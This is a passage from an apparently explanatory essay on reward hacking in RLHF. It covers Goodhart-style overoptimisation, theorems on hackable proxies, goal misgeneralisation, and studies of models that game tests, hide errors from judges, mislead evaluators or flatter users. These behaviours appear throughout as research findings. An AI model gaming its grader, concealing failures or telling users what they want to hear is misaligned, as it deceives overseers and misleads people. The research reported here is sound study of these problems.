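$$\lim_{x \to \infty} e^{tx}\, P(X > x) = \infty \quad \text{for every } t > 0$$

so that the chance of an error above $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential.

If the errors on the same 1,000 answers instead follow $P(X > x) = 1/x^3$ for every $x$ above 1, one error in 1,000 exceeds 10 and one in a million exceeds 100. The variance is smaller than in the first example, 0.75 instead of 1, but the largest error among 1,000 answers is usually around 10, while the best true quality is still only about 3.2. The winner is nearly always an answer that the grader has greatly overrated, and its true quality averages about 0.4. With a million answers, the winning score is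 usually above 100 and the winner's true quality averages about 0.04, so selecting harder has removed almost all of the gain.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that if quality and error are independent and the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than quality, the expected quality of the winners falls back to the average of all answers as the score needed to win rises. "Catastrophic" here means that the gain disappears. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, a 2023 essay, takes the name from "catastrophic forgetting", in which a model that learns a second task loses its skill at the first but does no worse than chance. Kwa and colleagues also prove that selection can raise true quality without limit if the errors are independent of quality and have light enough tails, and quality has no upper limit. Whether to optimise cautiously or at full speed therefore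 depends on the error's tail, as *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* puts it more simply.

Kwa and colleagues also show that RLHF's KL penalty, which is meant to keep a model close to its starting point, gives no reliable protection when errors have heavy tails. In the example above, the starting model has a 1 in $10^{18}$ chance of giving an answer with an error above a million. Suppose training raises this chance to 1 in 100,000 and changes nothing else. The average score rises by about 15 points, while the KL divergence is only about 0.0003. By comparison, picking the best of 1,000 answers produces a KL divergence of 5.9. The KL penalty for the trained model would therefore be tiny, although its answers are no better than before.

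Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, for such tails. The larger model's scores for 16,000 texts written by a chatbot were close to a bell curve. The team also searched for texts that the reward model overrated. A chatbot that produced the best of these 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of more than 13 and gain less than 0.03 points of reward. Both results suggest light tails, but the search covered a tiny part of all possible texts, and the researchers measured the tail of the score rather than of the error.

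Light tails are not enough if the errors depend on quality. In one of Kwa and colleagues' examples, a grader makes errors only on mediocre answers, those with quality between −1 and 1, and scores all others perfectly. The errors follow a bell curve centered on zero with a standard deviation of 2. A perfectly graded answer scores 8 only if its quality is 8, which is extremely rare. A mediocre answer can score 8 with an error of about four standard deviations, which is much more likely. Nearly every answer with a very high score is therefore mediocre, and the expected quality stays below 1 however high a score the developer requires. Real graders' errors probably do depend on quality, so the encouraging theorem about light tails doesn't cover them.

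### When a proxy cannot be hacked

A developer could avoid these problems with a proxy that was incomplete but never misleading. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) examines when such a proxy exists. A proxy is hackable, by the paper's definition, if it ranks any two policies, or ways of behaving, in the opposite order to the true reward. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable, and raising the proxy score never makes the true outcome worse.

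The main theorem applies to environments with finitely many states and actions, where the reward depends only on the current state and action. It also assumes that the set of policies contains an open set, which roughly means that developers can adjust some policy's action probabilities slightly in any direction and stay within the set. Under these assumptions, an unhackable proxy either gives every policy the same score, which makes it useless, or ranks the policies in exactly the same order as the true reward.

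The reason is geometrical. We can describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, counting later actions for less. Its value is a weighted sum of these frequencies, and the weights differ between the proxy and the true reward. If the two sets of weights rank policies differently, some small change in behaviour raises one sum while lowering the other.

Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Its owner values the three rooms equally, but the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom. If the robot has to commit to a fixed list of rooms, this proxy is unhackable, because it never gives a higher score to a list that the owner values less. The proxy becomes hackable if the robot can act at random. Cleaning only the attic, with a 50% chance each day, is worth an average of 0.5 by either measure. Cleaning only the kitchen, every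 day, is worth 0 by the proxy and 1 to the owner. The first plan therefore gets the higher proxy score, although the owner prefers the second. A language model also picks its words at random, with probabilities that training can adjust.

Skalse and colleagues found that a useful unhackable proxy always exists if the set of policies is finite. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a condition in this theorem to require that the policies' frequencies don't all lie on one straight line. If they do, a reward can only rank the policies in one direction along the line, rank them in the other, or treat them all alike. The paper also extends the theory to AI systems that plan using a learned model of the world. The impossibility result carries over to errors in that model, but the result for finite sets doesn't.

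Leike and his colleagues argued in 2018 that every good behaviour maximises some reward function. That is compatible with all this, because their argument concerns only the top of the ranking of policies. Skalse and colleagues consider the whole ranking because training rarely finds the best policy. Considering only the policies that the proxy rates as nearly optimal doesn't help, since that set still contains an open set.

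The theorem is much weaker evidence about what training will do. One misranked pair of policies makes a proxy hackable, even if training would never come near either of them. For example, a dishwashing reward would rank a robot that solved climate change below one that washed the dishes, but nobody expects a robot to discover how to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition may be too strict and that practitioners had usually been able to avoid reward hacking. They recommend using learned rewards to train a policy in a controlled setting, then validating the policy before releasing it.

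*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a definition of reward hacking that is closer to what developers fear. Hacking occurs when a proxy correlates with the true reward on the behaviour of some starting policy, but optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than it was at the start. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that a proxy repaired by its method is not hackable in this sense, because the policy that scores best on the repaired proxy earns at least as much true reward as the starting policy. This guarantee is useful but modest, since a model could lose all the benefit of its training and still meet it.

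### How OpenAI measured overoptimisation in 2022

The theorems don't show whether ordinary training reaches the point where a higher score means lower quality. Testing this with human judges would require huge numbers of comparisons at every stage of training. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI replaced the judges with a "gold" reward model, the 6-billion-parameter one from the InstructGPT project, and defined its score as the true quality of an answer. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the one it scored higher. The team trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels and then optimised a language model against each proxy. They could score the results with the gold model as often as they liked.

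The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. The team described the curves in terms of $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. When they picked the best of $n$ answers, the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

and for reinforcement learning it followed

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

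where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted separately for each method. The first represents the initial gain and the second how quickly further optimisation erodes it. By the first formula, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and is back at its starting value at twice that distance. By the second, it returns to the start at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak.

The team chose the formula for best-of-$n$ using data from up to 1,000 answers per prompt, then ran the experiment with up to 60,000 and found that the formula predicted the result. This sixtyfold increase raises $d$ only from about 2.4 to 3.2, so best-of-$n$ moves slowly away from the starting model. Reinforcement learning moved much further for the same gain. When the team compared the two methods by proxy score instead of distance, their curves looked similar.

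Gao and colleagues think the gold score fell because optimisation pushed the answers into a range where the proxy no longer tracked quality. If longer answers were always better in the training data, for example, the proxy would learn to reward length and keep rewarding it after extra length stopped helping. Independent noise could not have caused the fall, because the gold score would then have kept rising.

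Larger reward models withstood optimisation better. In reinforcement learning, $\alpha$ was almost the same for every size of reward model, while $\beta$ fell smoothly as the models grew, so the gold score peaked later and higher. More comparisons also helped, once there were more than about 2,000. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from the training than one with 1.2 billion, because it started from a better position, but both overoptimised by about the same amount. The KL penalty had only the same effect as stopping training earlier. It didn't raise the gold score at any given KL distance, though the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

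Christiano's Pong experiment had shown that fresh feedback is necessary, and the formula for reinforcement learning also gives a rough estimate of how much it helps. If developers divide training into $k$ equal stages and train a new reward model before each stage, the final gold score rises by $\beta d \log k$. Going from one stage to two adds about $0.7\beta d$, and so does going from two to four. This estimate assumes that the constants stay the same from stage to stage and that the distances add up, neither of which Gao and colleagues tested.

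Their experiment shows that overoptimisation happens in ordinary training and that better reward models delay it. But the researchers treated the gold model's scores as the truth, so the experiment leaves out every difference between what the labels reward and what people want. The gold and proxy models also shared a design, which may have made their errors more alike than those of a person and a reward model. The language models were too weak to manipulate a grader deliberately, and the researchers warn that their formulas may not hold for models that can.

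### How much more feedback can buy

Later experiments found the same pattern in methods that don't use a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined such methods, including Direct Preference Optimization, with GPT-4's preferences as the measure of true quality. The 2022 formula for reinforcement learning fitted these results too. Correcting the training objective for length didn't remove the overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

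Gao and colleagues had found no simple rule for the effect of more comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. If $M$ is the number of comparisons, $K$ is the KL divergence that developers allow and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of true quality, the gain in true quality is at most

$$\sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\; \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

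where $p$ is the fraction of all possible answers that suit a given prompt.

The limit has two parts. First, a model that stays close to its starting point can't be very selective, which caps the gain at $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. For the best of 1,000 answers, this cap is about 3.4, just above the 3.2 that a perfect grader achieves. Second, comparisons give no information about answers that nobody compared. Since $M$ comparisons cover at most $2M$ answers, the developer can do no better than pick the best suitable answer among those. The best of many draws from a bell curve improves very slowly as the number of draws grows, so under this limit, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises the achievable gain by only about 40%.

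Once $K$ exceeds roughly $\log(pM)$, further optimisation can't raise the limit and may exploit the proxy's errors. Aouad and colleagues recommend setting the KL allowance at about that level, so that it grows with the data. They tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The predicted pattern explained 97–99% of the variation in the results.

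The proof assumes that the quality of one answer reveals nothing about the quality of another. Real reward models generalise between answers, so the good fit in the experiments is better evidence for the rule than the proof. Neither the proof nor the experiments cover graders who are consistently wrong. Even when the only errors in feedback are random noise, each further improvement requires many times more feedback. Aouad and colleagues expect overoptimisation to be worse for AI agents that act over long periods. They cite a 2026 model by Marklund and colleagues in which an agent that optimises an imperfect objective over a very large range of outcomes fails catastrophically with high probability.

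### From possible failure to likely failure

The mathematics proves that if the range of possible behaviour is rich enough, a proxy that ranks behaviour even slightly differently from the true objective can mislead. It also proves that if rare errors are large enough, selection can remove all the benefit, and a KL penalty may not prevent this. It doesn't prove that developers will train hard enough to reach that point, or that the outcome will be worse than no training at all. Gao's experiments suggest that quality is likely to decline when developers train against a fixed reward model for too long. Developers can stop early or collect new comparisons if they have a trustworthy measure of when quality starts to fall, as the experiments did with the gold model.

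Much therefore depends on Wentworth's claim about the outermost signal. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger accepts much of the worry but expects the trouble to come later. When people can read a transcript and tell whether a model behaved badly, they have the equivalent of a gold model and can correct the problems they find. Hubinger wrote in late 2025 that people could still do this. Some transcripts had become so long that reviewers needed help from AI, but nothing the models did was fundamentally beyond human understanding. The good behaviour of those models is therefore evidence that feedback works while people can check the results, but only weak evidence about what happens once they can't.

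Hubinger uses a scale of difficulty from Chris Olah, a colleague at Anthropic, on which alignment might be as hard as building a steam engine, reaching the Moon or settling P versus NP, a famous problem in mathematics. If developers only have to train away faults they can easily detect, alignment is at the steam-engine end, and Hubinger expects them to succeed. He thinks the evidence so far does little to rule out that alignment is as hard as reaching the Moon. The hard part begins when a model's work is too complex for people to follow and its faults are too subtle for them to catch.

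Some of the research Hubinger recommends would let developers check a model without judging its outputs. One approach is interpretability, the study of a model's internal computations. A more capable model may be better at behaving well during a test, but Hubinger sees no clear reason why it should be better at not thinking about the test while doing so. By Wentworth's reasoning, a measure of a model's thoughts would also be a proxy, and training on it could teach the model to defeat it. Hubinger also wants researchers to build "model organisms", models deliberately given a known fault. Researchers can then measure how often an evaluation misses that fault before they rely on it for models whose faults they don't know.

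## The case that feedback shapes a model without setting its goal

Wentworth's argument is most worrying if training produces a model that tries to maximise the feedback signal. Alex Turner has argued since 2022 that training usually doesn't produce such a model. He thinks rewards change how a model thinks, and that developers should ask which habits of thought those changes strengthen. Whether the signal would be safe to maximise matters much less to him, because he thinks the model isn't trying to maximise it. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, Turner calls a grader that captures everything developers want "unnecessary, extremely hard, and unnatural".

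The comparison with a thermostat is weaker if Turner is right. A heater responds to its sensor for as long as it runs, but a language model usually receives rewards only during training. Afterwards, it runs on the parameters that those rewards changed.

### How a reward changes a model

In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, a reward $R$ for an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ changes the model's parameters $\theta$ by

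$$\Delta\theta = \eta\, R\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is again the probability of the answer, and the gradient $\nabla_\theta$ is the direction to move the parameters to make the answer more likely. $\eta$ sets the step size. The reward only multiplies the update. A positive reward makes the answer more likely, a negative one makes it less likely, and a reward of zero changes nothing. The formula works the same way whether or not the model has any notion that rewards exist.

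Suppose a model lies in reply to a certain question 60% of the time, and a single parameter controls this through the logistic formula that reward models use. The parameter and the gradient for a lie are then both about 0.4. If the learning rate $\eta$ is 0.5 and the grader gives the lie a reward of −1, the parameter falls by 0.2 and the model lies 55% of the time. If the grader misses the lie and gives it +1, the rate rises to 65%. Either update slightly changes how often the model lies, but nothing in the calculation gives it a desire for reward.

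Averaged over many answers, these steps raise the expected reward, since the formula comes from differentiating it. So the training algorithm moves the model towards higher reward even if the model has some other aim. Turner limits the claim to such algorithms, called policy-gradient methods. He agrees that AIXI, a theoretical agent defined to choose the action with the highest expected reward, would seize control of its reward signal.

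### A model caught lying about dogs

Turner gave Wentworth an example in the comments on the essay *Will capabilities generalise more*. A developer asks an AI whether it hates dogs, and it says yes. The developer then asks whether it admitted to hating dogs, and it says no. The developer penalises the lie. Perhaps the model lied because its earlier training on human text led it to predict that a person would lie at this point. The penalty weakens that line of reasoning and makes the model less likely to lie in similar situations.

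What the model learns depends on which situations it treats as similar. Turner suggests that it might learn "If a human would lie, then be honest", or something no person would think of. The same penalty is compatible with many other lessons:

- Tell the truth.
- Don't contradict anything you said earlier in the conversation.
- Don't lie about things the other person can check.
- Don't admit to hating dogs in the first place.
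- Say whatever the questioner will approve of.

Any of these would have avoided the penalty, but only the last makes approval the goal. Further questions could rule some of them out, but feedback never penalizes a lie that nobody can check.

In a small extension of the formula, the model answers honestly with probability $1/(1+e^{-z})$, where $z = a + bc$. Here $c$ is 1 when someone can check the answer and 0 when nobody can. The parameters $a$ and $b$ start at zero, so the model is honest half the time at first. Since all the feedback concerns answers that someone can check, each update changes $a$ and $b$ equally. When $z$ reaches 4 for those answers, $a$ and $b are both 2, so the model is honest 98% of the time when someone can check and 88% of the time when nobody can.

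If the model represents the chance of a check more prominently, so that $c$ is 3 instead of 1, each update changes $b$ three times as much as $a$. Training to the same 98% then leaves $a$ at 0.4, and the model is honest 60% of the time when nobody can check. The developer sees the same results in both cases. Penalties for detected lies can teach fairly general honesty, but how general depends on what the model already represents prominently.

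### Would a good optimiser find an approval-seeker?

Ramana Kumar, another alignment researcher, set out the rejoinder in the same exchange. An AI need not maximise its feedback, but developers do select it for scoring well. If their optimiser works, the resulting model will understand that someone is giving the feedback and will pursue that person's approval, because such a model scores highest. The rejoinder assumes only that this kind of model is possible and that training can find it.

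Turner answered "No" and pointed to humans. People probably value something like the brain's reward signal, but they don't generally organise their lives around maximising it. Kumar asked whether this was a comparison with evolution, which may be a much weaker optimiser than AI training algorithms. Turner replied that he meant learning within a person's lifetime. He thinks people are, in some ways, the best reinforcement learners anyone has seen.

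The human case is good evidence that powerful reinforcement learning can produce something other than a reward-seeker. It is weaker evidence about what usually happens, since it is a single example, and Turner accepts that some people do value reward for its own sake. People can also avoid a drug because they foresee what it would do to them, whereas a language model in training has little control over which tasks it practises.

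Turner also objects that training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward as for reward itself. If the goal in a maze is the only red object, an agent that seeks red things scores as well as one that seeks reward. But such agents score equally only if the grader is accurate. If the grader misjudges 2% of tasks, a model that always does the task properly scores 98%, while a model that always satisfies the grader can score 100%. Selection then favours the approval-seeking model, if training ever produces one. Turner concedes that training on many kinds of task may also favour it, because approval is one of the few things that solving mazes and writing sonnets have in common.

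In 2025 Turner withdrew one of his original arguments, which assumed that a model would form other goals before it learned what reward was. A language model is trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins. He now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than he did in 2022, though he still doesn't expect it to arise spontaneously from ordinary training.

Good behaviour in training can't settle the dispute. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* points out that a model could behave in ways that training favours whether it pursues reward, follows a patchwork of learned habits or has an almost arbitrary long-term goal.

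To test whether a model pursues reward, an experiment has to separate finishing the task from earning approval. Turner counts a model as a reward optimiser only if it reliably chooses reward over finishing the task when it can't have both. Researchers have begun to measure such choices in language models by telling the model that its grader and its user want different things. If Kumar's reply is right, models should follow the grader over the user more often as training continues, even when the training doesn't specifically encourage it.

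Turner and Wentworth's views moved closer after they talked in person. Turner agreed that developers can't solve alignment by treating an AI as a black box and adjusting its training according to how well it behaves, and that they also need theory to interpret what they observe. But he still saw no reason why using human approval as a reward would obviously fail.

### The coin at the end of the level

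*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) showed how a correct reward can teach the wrong goal. The researchers used CoinRun, a simple video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and dodges enemies and obstacles. Its only reward is 10 points for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers then moved it to random places, the agent still got past the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

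The grader had made no mistakes, since it rewarded the agent only for reaching the coin. But running to the right had earned just as many points as looking for the coin, and was apparently easier to learn. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which a model keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues an unintended goal.

The scores on the altered levels can also be misleading, because an agent that runs into the coin by accident can look partly successful. When *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment, the trained agent collected the moved coin in 59% of levels, but a baseline agent collected it in 55.5%. The small difference may only reflect the trained agent's greater skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

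Langosco and colleagues also examined the critic, a part of the system that predicts future reward and guides the agent's training. Its predictions were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. When the team made the end wall permeable, the critic gave its highest values just before the wall, but the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there. So the agent had learned to go right and the critic to value the wall, but neither had learned to value the coin.

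This fits Turner's account well. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh and Nguyen, 2024) reports signs that the agent's internal state doesn't represent the coin at all, and an agent can hardly pursue something it doesn't represent. But these agents were small networks that knew only the game, so the result is weak evidence about a language model that has read about graders and rewards.

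Trinh and Nguyen also let the agent ask a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations. This improved its performance, but when the decision to ask depended on the agent's internal state, it asked only after it had gone wrong.

More varied training helped. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), spreading the coins over the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. A mouse that Langosco and colleagues trained to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze needed more variation. It kept using the location as a guide until the cheese had appeared over quite a large area. In all these cases the researchers knew what to vary because they had created the ambiguity themselves.

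### What a perfect score leaves open

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) states the general problem formally. If two goals lead to the same behaviour throughout training, an agent trained on one may pursue the other once conditions change. Which goal it pursues depends on the model and the order of its training as well as the feedback.

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied this choice in 108 agents. They trained each agent to reach one kind of object in a maze, such as a red cross, and trained most of them on a second object afterwards. Then they put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first. A single score for each object correctly predicted the more popular one in about 90% of held-out pairs. Shape usually mattered more than colour, and preferences from the first stage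 of training persisted after the second. Langosco and colleagues had seen the opposite bias in their own maze, where an agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. So no simple rule carries over from one set-up to another, though Brown and Young could predict much of their agents' behaviour from the training history.

Language models can make the same kind of mistake. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) used correct rewards to train models on multiple-choice mathematics problems in which the right answer was always option A. They then tested the models on new problems with the options shuffled. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters chose A 99% of the time and got 26% right, about the same as guessing. The same model trained on shuffled options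 got 67% right.

Some models worked out the right answer and then chose A anyway. In a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, a language model that read the reasoning found this on 66% of the test problems, but a program that compared the final numbers found it on only 19%, so the true rate is uncertain. Larger Qwen models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, mostly kept solving the problems, even though they had the same incentive to pick A.

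A model that always picks A may have a blind habit or may believe that the grader wants A, and the experiment doesn't show which. Either way, a test of unseen problems would not have revealed the fault if the right answer had again been A every time. After further training on shuffled options, some models looked much better at mathematics, yet in two training runs the smaller Qwen model still chose A on about 84% of 50 questions from other subjects. A held-out evaluation has to include questions on which the intended goal and its rivals lead to different answers, and developers may not know which questions those are.

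### Right answers for the wrong reasons

If feedback works by strengthening habits of thought, a model could give only good answers in training and still get worse. Azarbal and Gillioz tested this in *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels* (2025). They gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems that each included one incorrect test, and told it to pass the tests even if this meant writing a special case for the incorrect one. The model did so 28% of the time. The researchers discarded those solutions, checked that the rest were honest, and trained the model on them without the instruction.

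The trained model cheated more often than before on new problems of the same kind. When the researchers kept the instruction during training, it cheated less. Half of the written reasoning that came with the honest solutions mentioned the tests, and a third stated an intention to pass them. Azarbal and Gillioz concluded that training had reinforced this focus on the tests along with the honest code. Turner, who had suggested the experiment, regards it as a success for his view.

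One critic replied that the result concerns written reasoning, which is part of the output the model learned to reproduce. Turner's original claim was about the computations inside the model, and training might produce the same words through different computations. Training on the code alone would have helped separate these explanations, but the researchers hadn't tried it. The effect also depended on the model, since GPT-4.1, which cheated often to begin with, cheated less after the same training.

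Developers can also use this mechanism to get better behaviour from poor feedback. In inoculation prompting, they change the training prompts to ask for the bad behaviour that the feedback fails to penalise. For example, in *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained models on code that worked only for the given tests, with prompts that asked for such code. In four settings, models trained with this method picked up less of the bad behaviour and lost little of the ability that the training was meant to teach. A plausible explanation is that when the prompt asks for cheating, training puts less pressure on the model to cheat in general.

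*Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* applies a similar idea to answers that the model writes during training. The model answers a prompt that discourages misbehaviour, and the algorithm then updates it as if the prompt had permitted misbehaviour. In one experiment, the feedback came from a lie detector that missed 30% of lies, and the reward model had learned to give higher scores to undetected lies than to the truth. Ordinary training made the model far more deceptive. When the researchers told the model to be honest while it wrote its answers but left that instruction out of the updates, it became slightly less deceptive than it was before training.

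These results support Turner's claim that a flawed grader need not produce a flawed model. But the developers must have some idea of what the grader gets wrong, and the bad behaviour may be hidden rather than removed. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) tested GPT-4.1 after training it on code with security flaws, because such training can make a model behave badly on unrelated questions. Adding an instruction to be malicious during training reduced this effect in standard tests, but the bad behaviour came back when the model was given some other instructions, including harmless ones.

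## Whether feedback carries what people want

Inoculation prompting and similar methods work only if developers know roughly what the grader gets wrong. A human grader may misjudge the output, for example by passing a program that contains a bug, or may understand the output but approve of something they wouldn't value on reflection, such as flattery. More careful checking reduces misjudgements but does little about approval of the wrong things. The optimists' first premise, that people recognise good behaviour more easily than they can specify it, requires both kinds of error to be small.

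### A robot hand that seemed to hold a ball

In 2017 OpenAI used human comparisons to train a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball. The judges watched through a single camera, which gave them little sense of depth. The hand learned to place itself between the camera and the ball so that it only appeared to grasp the ball. The researchers then added thick white lines to the scene, which helped the judges gauge distance.

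The judges knew what a grasp was and their preferences were fine, but they lacked one fact about the scene. The same method had taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, and Christiano and colleagues needed human judgements on less than 1% of their agents' behaviour. But a clip of a grasp, unlike a clip of a backflip, may not show everything that matters about it.

### When judges see only part of what happened

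*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) cites the robot hand and works out the general case. In its model, the judge sees only an observation of what happened, such as a log file. The judge forms a belief about what events produced the observation, then scores those events by their average value under that belief. $J$ is the true average value of an AI agent's behaviour, and $J_{\text{obs}}$ is the average value that judges would give it. Standard RLHF with unlimited data maximises $J_{\text{obs}}$.

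Judges overrate some outcomes and underrate others. If $E^+$ is the average amount of overrating and $E^-$ the average amount of underrating, then

$$J_{\text{obs}} = J + E^+ - E^-$$

Suppose training finds the behaviour that judges rate highest, but the best behaviour is a different one with a lower rating. Compared with the best behaviour, the trained behaviour has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ and a lower $J$, so $E^+ - E^-$ must be larger. Lang and colleagues prove that the judges must then overrate the trained behaviour more, underrate it less, or both, provided that the same events always produce the same observation. They call greater overrating deceptive inflation, because the agent gains by looking better than it is. They call reduced underrating overjustification, because the agent sacrifices real value to prove how well it is doing.

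One of their examples is an assistant that installs software and can suppress error messages. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the installation succeeds half the time. Success is worth 4, a failure with an error message is worth −2, and a failure with the message hidden is worth −3, because the user can't tell what went wrong. Installing openly is then worth 1 on average, and hiding errors is worth 0.5. But when the assistant hides an error, the judge sees a blank log, which could also mean that the assistant never tried (worth 0). If the judge puts the chance of a hidden failure at 10%, a blank log scores −0.3. Hiding errors then scores 1.85 on average, against 1 for installing openly, so training favours hiding them. Training would favour installing openly only if the judge thought that more than two thirds of blank logs concealed a failure.

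An overly suspicious judge causes the opposite problem. The assistant learns to produce long logs that the user doesn't want, because a silent success looks to the judge like no attempt. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who spends the whole weekly meeting proving that last week's work got done, leaving no time to plan the next step.

If the judge knew exactly how the assistant behaved, the errors would cancel out, but Lang and colleagues call this unrealistic. Developers could instead model what the judge knows and correct for it. In three of four small tests, this correction produced the best behaviour where ordinary RLHF had not. Sometimes the feedback doesn't contain the missing information. A successful installation looks the same to the judge whether or not the assistant had switched off error messages, so no number of comparisons will reveal which the user would prefer.

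### Do people accept more wrong answers after RLHF?

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with human judges. In one task, a model picked one of two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for it. Thirty-five people, who could read the passage, had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the other task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program the model had written was correct, and they could write and run their own tests. Judges in both tasks earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

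For the questions, the team tried two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on arguments like these and the other on visitors' votes on the website Arena. For programming, the reward was for passing the two simplest tests of each problem, since a pilot study had shown that people write two or three simple tests and rely on the result. This reward matched the students' verdicts almost as closely as those verdicts matched each other.

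RLHF barely changed how often the models were right, but people approved of their work more often. The last two columns cover only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | Wrong answers accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, verdicts on arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
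| Questions, Arena votes | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The students judging the programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them. But its wrong programs were more tangled, with fewer helper functions, so the students gave up reading them and relied on tests that the programs passed. When answering questions, the trained model defended wrong answers more consistently and with more convincing invented evidence. When Wen and colleagues trained on the true answers instead, the models improved and misled people far less often.

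Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, later examined the code and found serious problems with the question task. The reward models never saw the passage, so they could not determine whether an answer was correct. The model in training saw only about the first 500 tokens of passages that average about 5,000, and GPT-4o judged 86–88% of the questions unanswerable from that excerpt. Under these conditions the model could not learn to answer correctly, and in their rerun it picked the same letter about 98% of the time.

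Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer base model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose. They reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study. The original paper's first author told them that the missing passage reflected earlier experiments, in which human judges hadn't seen the full passage either.

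The critique greatly weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people. It supports the narrower claim, which Lang's theorem also predicts, that training rewards persuasion when the grader lacks the facts and can reward accuracy when the grader has them. A sensible developer would show the reward model the passage, but on hard enough tasks every available grader lacks some of the facts. The programming result is more relevant here because people do judge programs by a few simple tests. However, the training cut off about a third of the programming problems and limited solution length, which may have encouraged dense code.

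### Flattery

An assistant can also earn approval by telling people what they like to hear, which researchers call sycophancy. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found that assistants dropped correct answers when users challenged them and praised a piece of writing more if the user claimed to have written it. Both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with the user's mistake to a correct one. Wen and colleagues point out that, for the test with people, Sharma, Tong and colleagues had told a model to write deceptive answers. The test therefore shows that such answers can fool people, but not how often ordinary training produces them. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reports that Fanous and colleagues tested models on medical and mathematical questions and found that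 they switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 14.7% of cases after the user disagreed.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, studied flattery about people's own conduct. They gave eleven AI models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum in which people asked whether they had behaved badly and the community had said yes. On average, the models told the writer they were not at fault in 51% of cases. In two experiments with 1,604 people, those who got a flattering response were more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated the response about 9% higher in quality and said they were 13% more likely to use the AI again. Cheng and colleagues reported the same harm to relationships in the version published in *Science* in 2026, which has three experiments with 2,405 people.

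In the live experiment, Cheng and colleagues instructed one assistant to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as unjustified and morally unacceptable, whatever the user had done. People may simply have disliked being condemned. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) offers a fairer comparison. Five hundred people talked to a flattering, a neutral and a challenging AI and then chose one to continue with. Of these, 54.6% chose the flattering AI, compared with the third expected by chance. They tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than people who chose another AI to say that their choice had given the most useful advice.

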